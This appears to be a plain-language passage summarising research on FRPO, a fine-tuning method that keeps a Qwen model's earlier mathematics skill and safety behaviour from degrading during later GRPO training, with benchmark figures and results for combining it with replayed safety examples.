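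FRPO can protect ordinary skills too. The team trained a Qwen model on mathematics until it scored 73.0%, then fine-tuned it on code with LoRA. Its mathematics score fell to 42.3% after GRPO training, but only to 64.5% after FRPO. The coding scores were almost the same, at 62.5% and 62.4%. The best $\lambda$ for mathematics was 2, ten times the value for safety, because the mathematics rewards varied about ten times as much, so no single setting would be best for both.

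FRPO and replay can also work together. The researchers took 5% of the prompts in the safety training data, had each safety-trained model write new answers to them, and mixed these examples into the mathematics data. FRPO with this replay preserved safety better than GRPO with the same replay. Someone who downloads a hardened model could still benefit from adding a few safety examples to their training data.
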